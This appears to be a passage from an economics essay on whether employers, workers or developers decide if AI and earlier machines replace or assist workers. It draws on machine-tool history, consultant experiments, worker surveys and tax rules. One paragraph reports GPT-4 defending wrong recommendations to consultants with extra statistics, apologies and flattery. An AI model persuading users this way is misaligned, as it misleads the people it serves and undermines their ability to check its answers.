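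However, Air Force subsidies make it hard to credit numerical control's victory to technical merit alone. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959. From 1955 it paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, when the only complete example was in the MIT laboratory. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to worry about what an unsubsidised customer would pay. Technical merit explains why a maker of fighter aircraft chose numerical control, but it explains much less about why nobody sold record-playback to workshops making simple parts, since Gisholt's version disappeared after a leading maker of numerical control machines bought the company. The workshops' managers had no part in that supplier's decision.

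### Who programmed the machines

If managers chose numerical control to take knowledge away from machinists, they were often disappointed. Noble found that the machines could not produce accurate parts unless an operator corrected for worn tools, rough castings and programming errors. Some employers assigned unskilled people to the machines and soon had to upgrade the job. Operators also turned the speed dial down to 70 or 80% of the programmed rate, much as machinists had always paced their work. When managers locked the dials, operators could no longer make the corrections the parts needed. Noble therefore faults Braverman for inferring what happened in workshops from what managers intended. The labour historian Jeremy Brecher similarly objects that Braverman examined the design of work in isolation from workers' actions, which influence how managers design it.

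Employers also differed in what they intended. Kelley (1990), in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, compared plants that let shop-floor workers program their machines with plants that did not. The data came from a 1986–87 survey of production managers at a random sample of American factories in 21 industries. The technology and the product market alone did not determine who did the programming. Small plants belonging to small firms gave workers the most opportunity to program, even after Kelley adjusted for technical and economic conditions.

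This finding fits poorly with Braverman's account, because a general drive to remove skill should not leave so many operators writing programs. It also fits poorly with the idea that numerical control had managerial control built into it. Kuttner and Fallows both questioned that idea in an exchange of letters about Noble's later book. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote that aerospace firms did separate programming from cutting but had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. He thought the machines raised workers' skills in the small workshops, where most of them were installed. Fallows, a journalist who had reviewed the book, admired its history but found its claims about deskilling overstated. A businessman's letter is weak evidence on its own, but Kuttner's is consistent with Kelley's survey results for small firms.

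Kelley's result supports the view that employers decide, though perhaps less strongly than it first appears. A small workshop might need only ten hours of programming a week, too little to keep a specialist busy, so training a machinist is cheapest. Statistical adjustment removes such technical and economic differences only if the researcher has measured them. According to the control theory, the owner of a small workshop can see what everybody is doing and has less need of a machine to enforce the pace. Both explanations predict that machinists will do more programming in small firms, so the survey cannot distinguish between them.

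National differences raise the same problem. Chiles (1986) found that German companies using numerical control relied more on highly skilled shop-floor workers than British ones did. German managers may have had different ideas about authority, or they may have had more skilled machinists to hire. New technology also sometimes shifted skill from one job to another instead of eliminating it. In case studies by the US Office of Technology Assessment, programmable machines made the operator's job less challenging but maintenance more challenging.

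Noble argues in a footnote against treating control over workers as just another way to cut costs. An accountant can count slow work as a cost and a machine that prevents it as a saving. On a balance sheet, a machine that stops workers from slowing down can therefore look identical to one that cuts more metal per hour, and so could a gun used by a company's strike-breakers. Noble's objection is that calling all of them cost reductions hides why the company bought them. This is a fair point about explanation, but it also implies that the two motives often lead to the same purchase.

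An employer's desire for control can be distinguished from its desire for profit only where control costs money. Noble describes an American plant that let a group of workers on numerically controlled machines work without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale improved, and absenteeism, staff turnover and scrap all fell. Management ended the experiment after a few years. The company said that extending it, as the union wanted, would mean paying the participants' bonus to many more people. The union's agent said the company was losing control of its workforce. Figures for the bonus and the savings might show which motive was decisive, but Noble notes that firms seldom go back to check whether their investments in machinery paid off.

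### AI in a team where workers watch each other

A machine can also affect how hard people work without anybody intending to control them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) study an employer who can replace one member of a team with AI. To isolate the effect on motivation, they assume that AI does the work as well as a person and costs the employer as much to run as it would take to compensate a person for the effort, so the only difference is that AI never shirks.

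In the basic model, the team members work one after another. Each sees whether the previous step got done, but not whether a person or AI did it. The employer sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and pays the workers only if it does.

Suppose each member of a three-person team will work only if doing so raises their expected pay by at least $105. AI also costs $105. The project is certain to succeed if everyone works, and each person who shirks halves the chance of success. If only the last worker shirks, the chance falls to 50%, so the employer has to promise that worker $210 if the project succeeds. The first worker needs only $120, because if the first worker shirks, the middle worker notices and sees little point in working, then the last worker does the same, and the chance of success falls to 12.5%. The middle worker, whose shirking would affect only the last, needs $140.

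| Whom AI replaces | First worker's pay | Middle worker's pay | Last worker's pay | Cost of AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $120 | $140 | $210 | $0 | $470 |
| First worker | – | $140 | $210 | $105 | $455 |
| Middle worker | $210 | – | $210 | $105 | $525 |
| Last worker | $140 | $210 | – | $105 | $455 |

Replacing the middle worker with AI raises the total cost by $55, even though AI costs $105 and the worker $140. AI does its step whatever the first worker does, so the last worker never learns that anything is wrong and keeps working. The first worker can now shirk without causing the last worker to shirk too, and so must be paid $210 to keep working. Replacing the last worker saves only $15, even though that worker costs $105 more than AI, because both of the others need higher pay.

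The employer can do slightly better by using AI unpredictably. With these numbers, the best policy is to replace the first worker in about 45% of projects and the last in about 55%, without telling the team which. This costs about $448 on average. Cheng and colleagues show that in any three-person team of this type, the employer never replaces the middle worker. The employer sometimes leaves AI unused when the first person to make an effort contributes disproportionately to the chance of success, because a team that knows AI is always present then has less to fear from shirking.

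In an extension, Cheng and colleagues let AI take over part of a worker's tasks, and find that the employer prefers to replace all of them or none, so assistance is never the best choice. If AI does 40% of the work, it saves 40% of the effort but also hides shirking 40% of the time, so the worker's total pay stays the same and the employer still has to pay for the AI. This result depends on leaving out the other benefits of assistance, such as a person catching the AI's mistakes, so it is a poor guide to whether the invoice clerk should approve drafts.

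The model is not supported by data, and its main results depend on its assumptions. If workers can tell which colleague is AI, the employer gains nothing from unpredictability. If AI is free and unlimited, the employer replaces everybody. If AI stops working whenever the previous step is missing, the chain is intact again and the employer always replaces the last worker, for a total of $365 in the example. Cheng and colleagues doubt that existing AI systems respond to shirking in this way. But an invoice tool that stops when the purchase order is missing already does so in part, and a programmer could add that check in an afternoon.

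The employer in this model minimises costs, but comparing costs one task at a time fails to achieve this. The cost rule takes the wage for a task as given, whereas in this model replacing one worker changes what the employer has to pay the others. An employer who looked only at the first worker's task would see no connection with the AI further down the line.

### Bargaining and worker voice

The discussion so far has assumed that the employer decides alone. Worker voice is the formal influence of employees on workplace decisions, through unions, works councils or consultation. One possible effect is slower adoption of machines, because most employees want to keep their jobs. Strikes over pay rates for numerically controlled machines were common in American factories in the 1960s, and one closed GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month in 1965.

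Employees can slow investment even without striking, if the employer expects them to claim part of the gains later. Suppose a tool costs $100,000 and saves $150,000. If the union can bargain for half the savings after the employer has paid for the tool, the employer keeps $75,000 and loses $25,000 overall. An employer who foresees this does not buy the tool. But if the two sides agree beforehand to split the net gain of $50,000, each is $25,000 better off and the employer buys it. The union can therefore block the purchase or make it possible, depending on when it bargains and whether each side trusts the other to keep the agreement.

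Higher pay can speed up adoption too, since the cost rule favours machines where workers cost more. If a union raises the invoice clerk's wage from $30 to $36 an hour, a tool that costs $2.75 per invoice becomes the cheaper option. A promise that they will keep their jobs also gives workers less reason to hide what they know from the people installing the machine.

Giving workers a say may also change what the technology is used for. Noble compares GE's Lynn plant with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many employees, made similar products and used the same types of computer-controlled machine tools. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit a machine's program, and the controls were often locked. At Kongsberg, where one programmer told Noble that the operator knew best, operators routinely changed the programs by reordering or removing steps.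 Once a programmer had approved the corrected version, it went into the factory's program library.

The Norwegian arrangement came out of several years of bargaining. In 1971 the Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the government's computing centre to study the new systems without management's involvement. This led to textbooks for shop stewards, a new post of "data shop steward" to examine each proposed system, and agreements that gave the union a right to join in decisions about technology. Noble warns that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway, with a powerful union in a close-knit town and a factory that mattered to national policy. Because the two plants differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much of the contrast was due to workers' say in decisions, but it does show that the machines could be used either way.

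Whether bargaining leads to broader jobs may depend on its form. Lindbeck and Snower, in *Centralized Bargaining, Multitasking and Work Incentives*, argue that when unions and employers set wages centrally, individual firms cannot reward workers for taking on the right mix of tasks, which makes jobs that combine tasks harder to sustain. An agreement within one company can instead broaden jobs. *What does transformation mean to workers?* describes a deal between the car maker Chrysler and the United Auto Workers union that included fewer job categories, teamwork, extensive training and pay that rose with a worker's skills. The teams also took over some responsibility for production and quality.

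The cost view can easily explain why a union delays a machine, because strikes and higher wages are costs. Kongsberg is harder to explain this way. Noble reports that locking out the operators at Lynn led to worse parts and more idle machines, especially on night shifts, when no programmer was there to fix a faulty program. If so, keeping operators away from the controls cost GE money, and anyone who holds the cost view has to explain what GE gained in return. The gain may have been lower pay, since operators who wrote programs could have demanded a higher grade. Noble does say that managers worried about upsetting their system of job grades, but he also says that they were afraid of losing control. In *Forces of Production*, Noble (2011) describes technology as "an evolving range of possibilities from which people choose". Management made that choice at Lynn, while the union at Kongsberg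 had won a share in it. An employer in either place could still look for the cheapest option among those that remained.

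## The view that workers decide by how they use the tool

The machinists who slowed down their numerically controlled machines made a decision that their managers wanted to make for them. A general-purpose AI assistant leaves workers many more such decisions because it has no fixed role in any job. A worker can use the same assistant to write a whole report or just to correct its spelling. On the view that workers decide, whether AI replaces or assists a person depends largely on how that person chooses to use it, often without asking anyone.

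The view fits some technologies better than others. If a company connects an invoice tool straight to its payment system, the clerk has nothing left to decide. A clerk with a chat assistant and a folder of unpaid bills can decide whether to use the assistant, which steps to hand over, how closely to check the results, and whether to tell the employer about any time saved.

### Four decisions

People in the same occupation differ in whether they use AI at all, partly because of how they think others will judge them for it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers on an online platform did a categorisation task with AI recommendations. When other people could see how much they relied on the AI, workers relied on it less and performed worse. Their worry about being judged had some basis, because when workers evaluated one another, following three more AI recommendations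 counted against a person slightly more than one wrong answer did.

A worker who uses the assistant can ask it to find the purchase order, compare the quantities or reach the verdict. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people learn when AI can do their practice problems, cites evidence that people misjudge what they know and therefore hand over the wrong work. It also cites Wang and Lee's analysis of 1.8 million prompts, in which seeing what their use cost changed how users divided the work with the model. They tended to guide it with detailed instructions, where they had previously let it search for a solution.

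*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, a small difference between workers in how reliably they spot errors can change which option they choose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant gets 3 invoices in 100 wrong, checking an invoice takes one minute, and each wrong payment later takes the clerk 50 minutes of phone calls and corrections. Doing the work by hand takes five minutes an invoice, so no clerk would choose it. Without checks, the clerk can expect to spend 1.5 minutes per invoice on corrections. A clerk who catches 70% of the errors reduces this to 0.45 minutes, or 1.45 minutes including the check, so checking saves a little time. For a clerk who catches 60%, the total is 1.6 minutes, so skipping the check is faster. The two clerks are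 almost equally good at spotting errors, but the one who checks lets through 0.9 wrong payments per 100 invoices, while the one who doesn't lets through 3.

The company might prefer both clerks to check. At $30 an hour, checking 100 invoices costs it $50, and even the weaker checker would prevent 1.8 wrong payments, which saves $360 if each one costs $200. But clerks may not always do what is cheapest for the company, because checking takes their time and the company bears most of the loss from a wrong payment. If they did, the cost rule would predict their behaviour without a separate theory about workers.

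Whether workers tell their employer they use the tool affects jobs most directly. In the earlier invoice example, a company needed about three clerks instead of five when the clerks approved drafts. If the clerks make the drafts with their own chat assistants and don't tell the employer, the employer sees five people processing the same number of invoices as before and has no obvious reason to shrink the team. Some employees hide the time they save. Freelancers face a similar choice with clients. Of 41 freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 gave the most common answer, that they would disclose their use of AI only if a client asked, and 3 would not disclose it at all.

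### Consultants with the same tool and the same task

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied several of these decisions in an experiment with 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Walsh describes the set-up in *3 ways to use AI*. The researchers gave each participant interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company, and asked for a memo telling the chief executive which brand to invest in. They scored the memo on whether it recommended the correct brand and on how persuasive it was. Participants could use a platform built on OpenAI's GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked. The platform recorded each exchange, and the researchers interviewed the participants afterwards.

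*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultants fell into three groups, although none received different instructions about how to work with the AI. The researchers distinguished the groups by who chose what to do and who chose how to do it.

| Mode | Share | Who chose what to do | Who chose how to do it | Quality of the memo | Reported effect on skills |
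|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Consultant | Largely the AI | Persuasive, but less accurate than centaurs' | Learned to work with AI and kept existing expertise |
| Centaur | 14% | Consultant | Consultant | Most accurate, and persuasive | Deepened business expertise but learned little about AI |
| Self-automator | 27% | AI | AI | Less accurate than centaurs' and least persuasive | Gained neither kind of skill |

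Cyborgs talked to the AI throughout the assignment, breaking the problem into parts and disputing some of the answers. Centaurs used it for narrower purposes. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one or two prompts. Of these, 44% (about 12% of all the consultants) submitted the AI's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

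AI replaced nearly all of the self-automators' analysis, though a loose definition would still count them as assisted, because all 244 consultants were responsible for their memos. The tool, its price and the task were the same for everyone, so they can't explain why AI replaced more of the analysis for some consultants than for others.

That result is strong evidence against the idea that a tool's capability determines how people use it, but the consultants had no supervisor requiring a particular method and no client waiting. The experiment therefore shows how much people differ when nobody directs them, and they would probably differ less under a strict employer. The share of self-automators could nevertheless be higher in ordinary offices. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were diligent and knew they were being studied, and that copying and pasting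 is far more common in many organisations.

The ranking by accuracy is less certain. Consultants chose their own mode, so the better analysts may have preferred to work as centaurs. They also used GPT-4, a model from 2023 that sometimes recommended the wrong brand in very confident language, and centaurs did well partly because they relied on their own analysis. If a model solved the case correctly, self-automators would also get the right answer, and they would finish sooner.

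The claim about skills matters more in the long run, since a consultant who never does the analysis may eventually be unable to check it. But one assignment is too short to show whether expertise grows or fades, even if people report such changes in interviews. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested learning more directly, with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles first without AI, then with the option to request its help, and then without it again. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability. This fits the pattern among the consultants, where cyborgs used AI constantly and still learned something. However, participants chose how hard to try, so the more motivated ones might have improved more anyway.

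Workers who choose to check an answer may not check it well either. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports on 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers in a similar exercise. GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies and flattery but kept its conclusion. A consultant could spend half an hour challenging a wrong answer and end up more convinced of it. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which is closer to what centaurs did.

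### What workers want from AI

A study of one assignment at one firm can't show how people in other occupations would use AI. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations what they wanted from AI. Their database, WORKBank, holds the answers, which were collected between January and May 2025 and cover 844 O*NET tasks that can be done on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves, and before rating each one they had to consider how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job.

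The survey had two main questions. One asked workers to suppose that AI could do the task completely, and to say how much they would want it to, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The other asked how much collaboration between worker and AI the task would need if AI assisted with it. The five possible answers form the Human Agency Scale:

- H1: The AI does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: The AI needs minimal human input to do the task well.
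- H3: The person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: The AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: The AI cannot function without a person's continuous involvement.

Shao and colleagues regard H1 and H2 as suited to automation and the other three levels as suited to augmentation.

Workers were positive about fully automating 46.1% of the tasks, which means their average rating was above 3 ("moderately"). Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more. The most common reason workers gave for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Tax preparers gave automated appointment scheduling the top rating of 5, while editors gave automated writing of articles and other text an average of 1.6. In arts, design and media as a whole, workers were positive about automating only 17.1% of tasks.

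On the Human Agency Scale, H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2%. Shao and colleagues describe this as a wish for equal partnership. That reading is slightly generous, because they asked workers how much collaboration a task would *need*. A clerk who dislikes checking invoices but doubts that AI can do it alone might well answer H3.

The averages also conceal wide variation in how workers rated the same task. After allowing for differences in age, education, attitudes to AI and similar characteristics, only about 5% of the remaining variation in workers' desire for automation was between tasks, and the other 95% was between ratings of the same task. Some of this is noise, because people answer rating questions inconsistently. But if much of it is real, two people with the same task often want different things from AI, as we would expect if workers decide how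 the tool is used.

WORKBank's ranking of tasks is less reliable than its overall figure of 46.1%, because it has at most about eight ratings per task on average. With so few ratings, chance alone typically moves a task's average by about 0.4 points, while the true averages typically differ from one another by less than 0.3. The overall figure is a reasonable summary of workers' lukewarm attitude, but it would be unwise to conclude that workers want AI to do a particular task because it averaged 3.1.

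Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task required. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for the remaining quarter. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks had one of the ten largest gaps. The clerks most often wanted to keep a little human input (H2), while the experts most often thought AI could already do the task alone (H1).

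The expert ratings describe the AI of early 2025 and are now out of date. The experts put only two occupations mainly at H5, mathematicians and aerospace engineers, and one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Experts rating the same tasks today would probably choose lower levels for many of them, which would widen the gap unless workers' wishes have also changed. Experience with better tools might have made workers more willing to hand work over or more worried about their jobs.

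The gap is likely to be most uncomfortable where people enjoy their work. In WORKBank, workers were less keen to automate tasks they liked. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks and used a language model to extend the ratings to about 10,000 tasks. Tasks that AI was likely to affect scored somewhat higher for happiness and freedom than other computer-based tasks. The differences were small, and a similar one for creativity disappeared when they used only the human ratings. Still, the results give little support to the hope that AI will do the tedious tasks and leave people the ones they like.

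### Wishes, orders and supervision

An employer can ignore these wishes. It can buy a tool that pays invoices without the clerk, require consultants to start every memo from an AI draft, or block AI on company computers. Encouragement alone also has an effect, as Danish employees use chatbots more when their employer encourages it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) objects that preference studies examine what workers want AI to do, while people whose employer has already deployed a system must work within whatever authority they have left. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that forecasts that omit workers' wishes will predict too much displacement, but only where workers keep control over how they do their work. An accounts clerk may have much less control than a consultant.

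WORKBank suggests that workers' desire for automation is a poor predictor of how much they use AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations with Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Some of these occupations employ few people, so a low share is partly to be expected. But workers who want to hand over a task may also lack permission to put company data into a chatbot, or a tool that connects to the company's systems.

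Defenders of this view can reply that employers find it easier to give orders about AI than to enforce them. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose companies banned generative AI. Five of them admitted using it secretly, some on a personal laptop. The sample is very small, and these workers had unusually strong reasons to break the rule because they feared being slower than their colleagues without AI. Even so, workers who can evade a ban by using another computer still have some choice about whether to use AI.

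Requiring people to use AI well is harder than forbidding its use. Candelon and colleagues note that an employer who counts how often staff accept or edit AI output can't tell a self-automator from a cyborg who spent an hour challenging the model's output and then accepted the improved version. Workers seldom volunteer how they used the tool. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work. Among the interviews that touched on how much labour had gone into a piece of work, 82% described the worker concealing the amount or leaving it unclear, and fewer than 6% described the worker avoiding such concealment or ambiguity. One software developer had AI "do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. The 82% isn't a rate of deceit, because it includes people who merely said nothing.

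These studies also show how an employer could learn how workers use the tool. BCG's consultants worked on a platform that kept every prompt, so the researchers could see who had pasted in the whole assignment. Van Nuenen and colleagues used a language model to classify their interviews, and its labels mostly agreed with those of two human coders. A company that owns its chat platform could classify its employees' conversations the same way, at far less cost than having supervisors read them. Detailed use is hard to supervise mainly when workers use a private account or do their checking away from the screen.

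The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* used AI less and did worse when their use was visible, so an employer who supervises closely may lose some of the tool's benefit. Katherine Kellogg, another of the consultant study's authors, suggests changing the interface instead, for example to show how uncertain an answer is or to make users answer some questions before they start a conversation. A consultant in a hurry could still answer carelessly, but pasting in the whole assignment would no longer be the easiest way to begin.

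## The view that developers and tax rules decide in advance

On the view that developers decide, they make most of the important choices before a technology reaches the workplace. Whether a chat assistant makes users answer questions before they start, for example, is up to its designers, who usually decide long before a consultant or a clerk sees it. Inventors have picked the problems to work on, and product teams have settled which actions the software will take without asking anyone. Tax law has made some of the resulting products cheaper to use than others. Employers and workers still choose, but only among the options that remain.

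For this view to be right, inventions must differ in how they affect workers, and those differences must exist before anyone uses them. Developers, or the people who set their incentives, must also have had a real choice about which inventions to pursue. The evidence that inventions differ is better than the evidence for such a choice.

### Two ways a patent can resemble an occupation

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's list of tasks in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and its job titles in the Census Bureau's index. They treated the job titles as a description of what the occupation produces. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled an occupation's tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's output.

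For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the tasks of mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matches the job title "Technician, fingernail", because it gives nail technicians another service to sell. The study therefore uses "augmentation" in an unusual sense, to cover inventions that make an occupation's output better, more varied or more useful, whether or not they help anyone with an existing task.

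Autor and colleagues compared the texts by converting each one into numbers that represent the meaning of its words, so a patent and a job description can match even if they use different vocabulary. In each decade they kept the most similar 15% of patent–occupation pairs and gave more weight to patents that other inventors often cited. The total for an occupation is its exposure to that kind of invention.

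A growing occupation may attract inventors, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later patents. They estimated that 10% more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by 0.36% per decade, while 10% more exposure to automation lowered it by 0.42%. Augmentation patents, but not automation patents, also led to new job titles.

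These results count against the view that only employers' decisions matter, because the wording of a patent when it is granted helps predict employment years later. But the results are averages over whole occupations, so two employers may still have used the same invention differently.

They are also of limited help to anyone who wants developers to choose better inventions. Occupations with many automation patents tend to have many augmentation patents too, with a correlation of 0.74 from 1980 to 2018. A single patent can count as both. For example, a patent for storing confidential information resembles the output of computer systems analysts and the tasks of billing clerks, so it counts as augmentation for the analysts and automation for the clerks. The estimates also rely on unexpected breakthroughs. If inventors simply follow where a breakthrough leads, the content of an invention matters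 a great deal to workers even though nobody chose it for its effect on them. Autor and colleagues leave open how far incentives can change the direction of invention.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that developers have a choice and too often choose replacement. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a machine succeeds if nobody can distinguish its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have aimed to imitate people ever since. A machine that does what a worker already does makes the worker easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining position. Income and then political influence pass to whoever controls the machines. The trap is an equilibrium in which the people who lost power cannot regain it.

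Researchers like building machines that imitate human work because people already do the tasks, so they know in advance that the tasks are possible and useful. A professor can assign such a project to a graduate student with some confidence. Managers like imitation because they can replace a person with a machine in one task, leave the rest of the business unchanged and easily measure the saving. Wages are the largest item in most companies' budgets, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers.

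Brynjolfsson thinks this is a mistake even on commercial grounds. He imagines that engineers in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their time, including herding, pottery and bloodletting. The Greeks would have lived in leisure, but with nothing close to modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

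The examples are good evidence that new products are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones. They are weaker evidence against replacing workers, because new products often do that too, as Amazon's website does by selling goods without cashiers.

### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard needs a few days' training and earns about $40,000 a year, while the controller needs years of training and earns about $145,000.

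They then sort technologies into five categories, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Uncertain |
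| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | A clip-on device that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| New task-creating: people have new things to do | Fibre-optic networks that need specialists to plan and install them | Rises |

Better tools have an uncertain effect because, as in the earlier drill example, the product's price can fall faster than output rises. New tasks avoid this problem because they add to the kinds of work employers want people to do. They also avoid the rivalry that expertise-levelling creates, since nobody was doing the work before. This is why Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call only new task-creating technology "unambiguously pro-worker".

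Their example of aircraft mechanics shows how much may depend on design. American mechanics had median pay of $79,000 in 2024, and need vocational training and federal exams to become certified. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline could buy:

- The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct a worker with no special training. The airline still needs somebody's hands, but it no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's knowledge.
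- The Assistant recommends tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics can deal with rarer faults, but beginners can also take on jobs that only veterans used to do.
- Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, using simulations. Hardly anybody does this work yet, so the newcomers take nothing from existing technicians.

The view's best point is that the Automator and the Assistant would leave mechanics with different jobs, even though both tools might rely on a similar ability to recognise a fault. The example is hypothetical, however, and Liftoff harms no workers only because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that there are almost no existing spacecraft technicians. They admit that a second version of Liftoff would bring competition for the people trained by the first. Such a technology therefore benefits workers "unambiguously" only while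 its tasks are new, and the benefit may not go to the people who need it most. Since 1980, automation has displaced many production and office workers, while much of the new work has been in professional and managerial jobs that often require more education.

### Why developers might build too much automation

If tools like the Assistant make workers more productive, companies should want to buy them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider whether such tools are impractical or less profitable, but they think misaligned incentives explain more.

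One of these incentives arises when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, a difference economists call a rent. Suppose a company's specialists earn $40 an hour because production depends on them, but could earn only $30 elsewhere. A machine that does an hour of their work for $35 saves the company $5, so the company buys it. But the economy is $5 worse off, because the machine uses $35 of resources to free labour worth only $30 elsewhere. The company's owners gain by taking a larger share of a smaller total. Managers in conflict with a union may have a further reason to buy such a machine, because it makes the company less dependent on the union's members.

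Developers respond to what these customers want, and their products, sales staff and expertise also suit automation. Start-ups tend to build what the dominant companies might buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also point to ideology. They say many AI researchers see artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as their field's highest goal, and so have little interest in tools that depend on a person's skill.

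The explanation about rents is the most precise of these, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do direct automation at tasks with high rents. But it mainly describes a decision by the employer. The explanations about developers are plausible but much harder to verify. Acemoglu and colleagues base their belief that too little investment goes into pro-worker tools on anecdotes and an "informal assessment", and they expect competition to correct part of any shortfall. In the version published by the Brookings Institution, they say that the failures lead to "systematic underinvestment". In the abstract of the working paper, they say only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which is closer to what their evidence supports.

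They also argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas a collaborator can be useful despite its mistakes. The earlier comparison of AI with and without review suggests that an automation tool need not be nearly flawless for tasks in which errors have minor consequences.

Two real products pose a more serious problem for the idea that developers decide in advance. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, developed with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It turns work orders into prompts, suggests cleaning products and checks by camera whether a job is complete. Amazon Flex is a phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider Companion potentially pro-worker and Flex not, but they guess that the two use much the same technology. "The difference between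 these tools is intention rather than technology," they write. They do not know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Companion to watch and control cleaners.

If an employer can use a product designed to assist workers to replace them instead, or the reverse, its developer has decided little about how it will be used. Simon Johnson seems to accept this. He told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance", but also that the outcome depends on what business leaders want to do with AI. The second claim is close to the view that employers decide how a technology is used when they design jobs.

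### The tax argument

Tax rules can influence whether companies use technology to replace or assist workers. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but the first also owes payroll tax, and its employees pay tax on their wages. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

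This comparison exaggerates the problem. The first company generates a thousand salaries as well as the $1 billion, so the government would collect more from it even if all income were taxed at the same rate. Also, few clerks pay the top rate. The effective tax rate is a better measure because it accounts for deductions and the taxes that ordinary workers and companies actually pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues support their claim that US tax law favours automation by citing *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. The study estimated the effective tax rate on labour at roughly 25% to 34%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, which let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year. That deduction began to shrink in 2023, but a July 2025 law restored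 it in full and made it permanent. The gap between the tax rates on labour and equipment has therefore probably returned to about what it was after the 2017 reform.

Taxes matter most when a person and a machine cost nearly the same. Suppose that before tax a clerk needs to receive $2.00 for checking an invoice, while the owner of a machine needs $2.20. If tax takes 25% of what the employer pays for labour and 5% of what it pays for the machine, the employer pays $2.67 for the clerk and $2.32 for the machine. The employer therefore chooses the machine, although it uses more resources. If both rates were 15%, the clerk would cost $2.35 and the machine $2.59, so the employer would choose the clerk. But if the machine's owner needed only 50 cents, the employer would choose the machine under either system. The tax argument is therefore strongest for the technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo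 call "so-so", which displace workers while saving very little.

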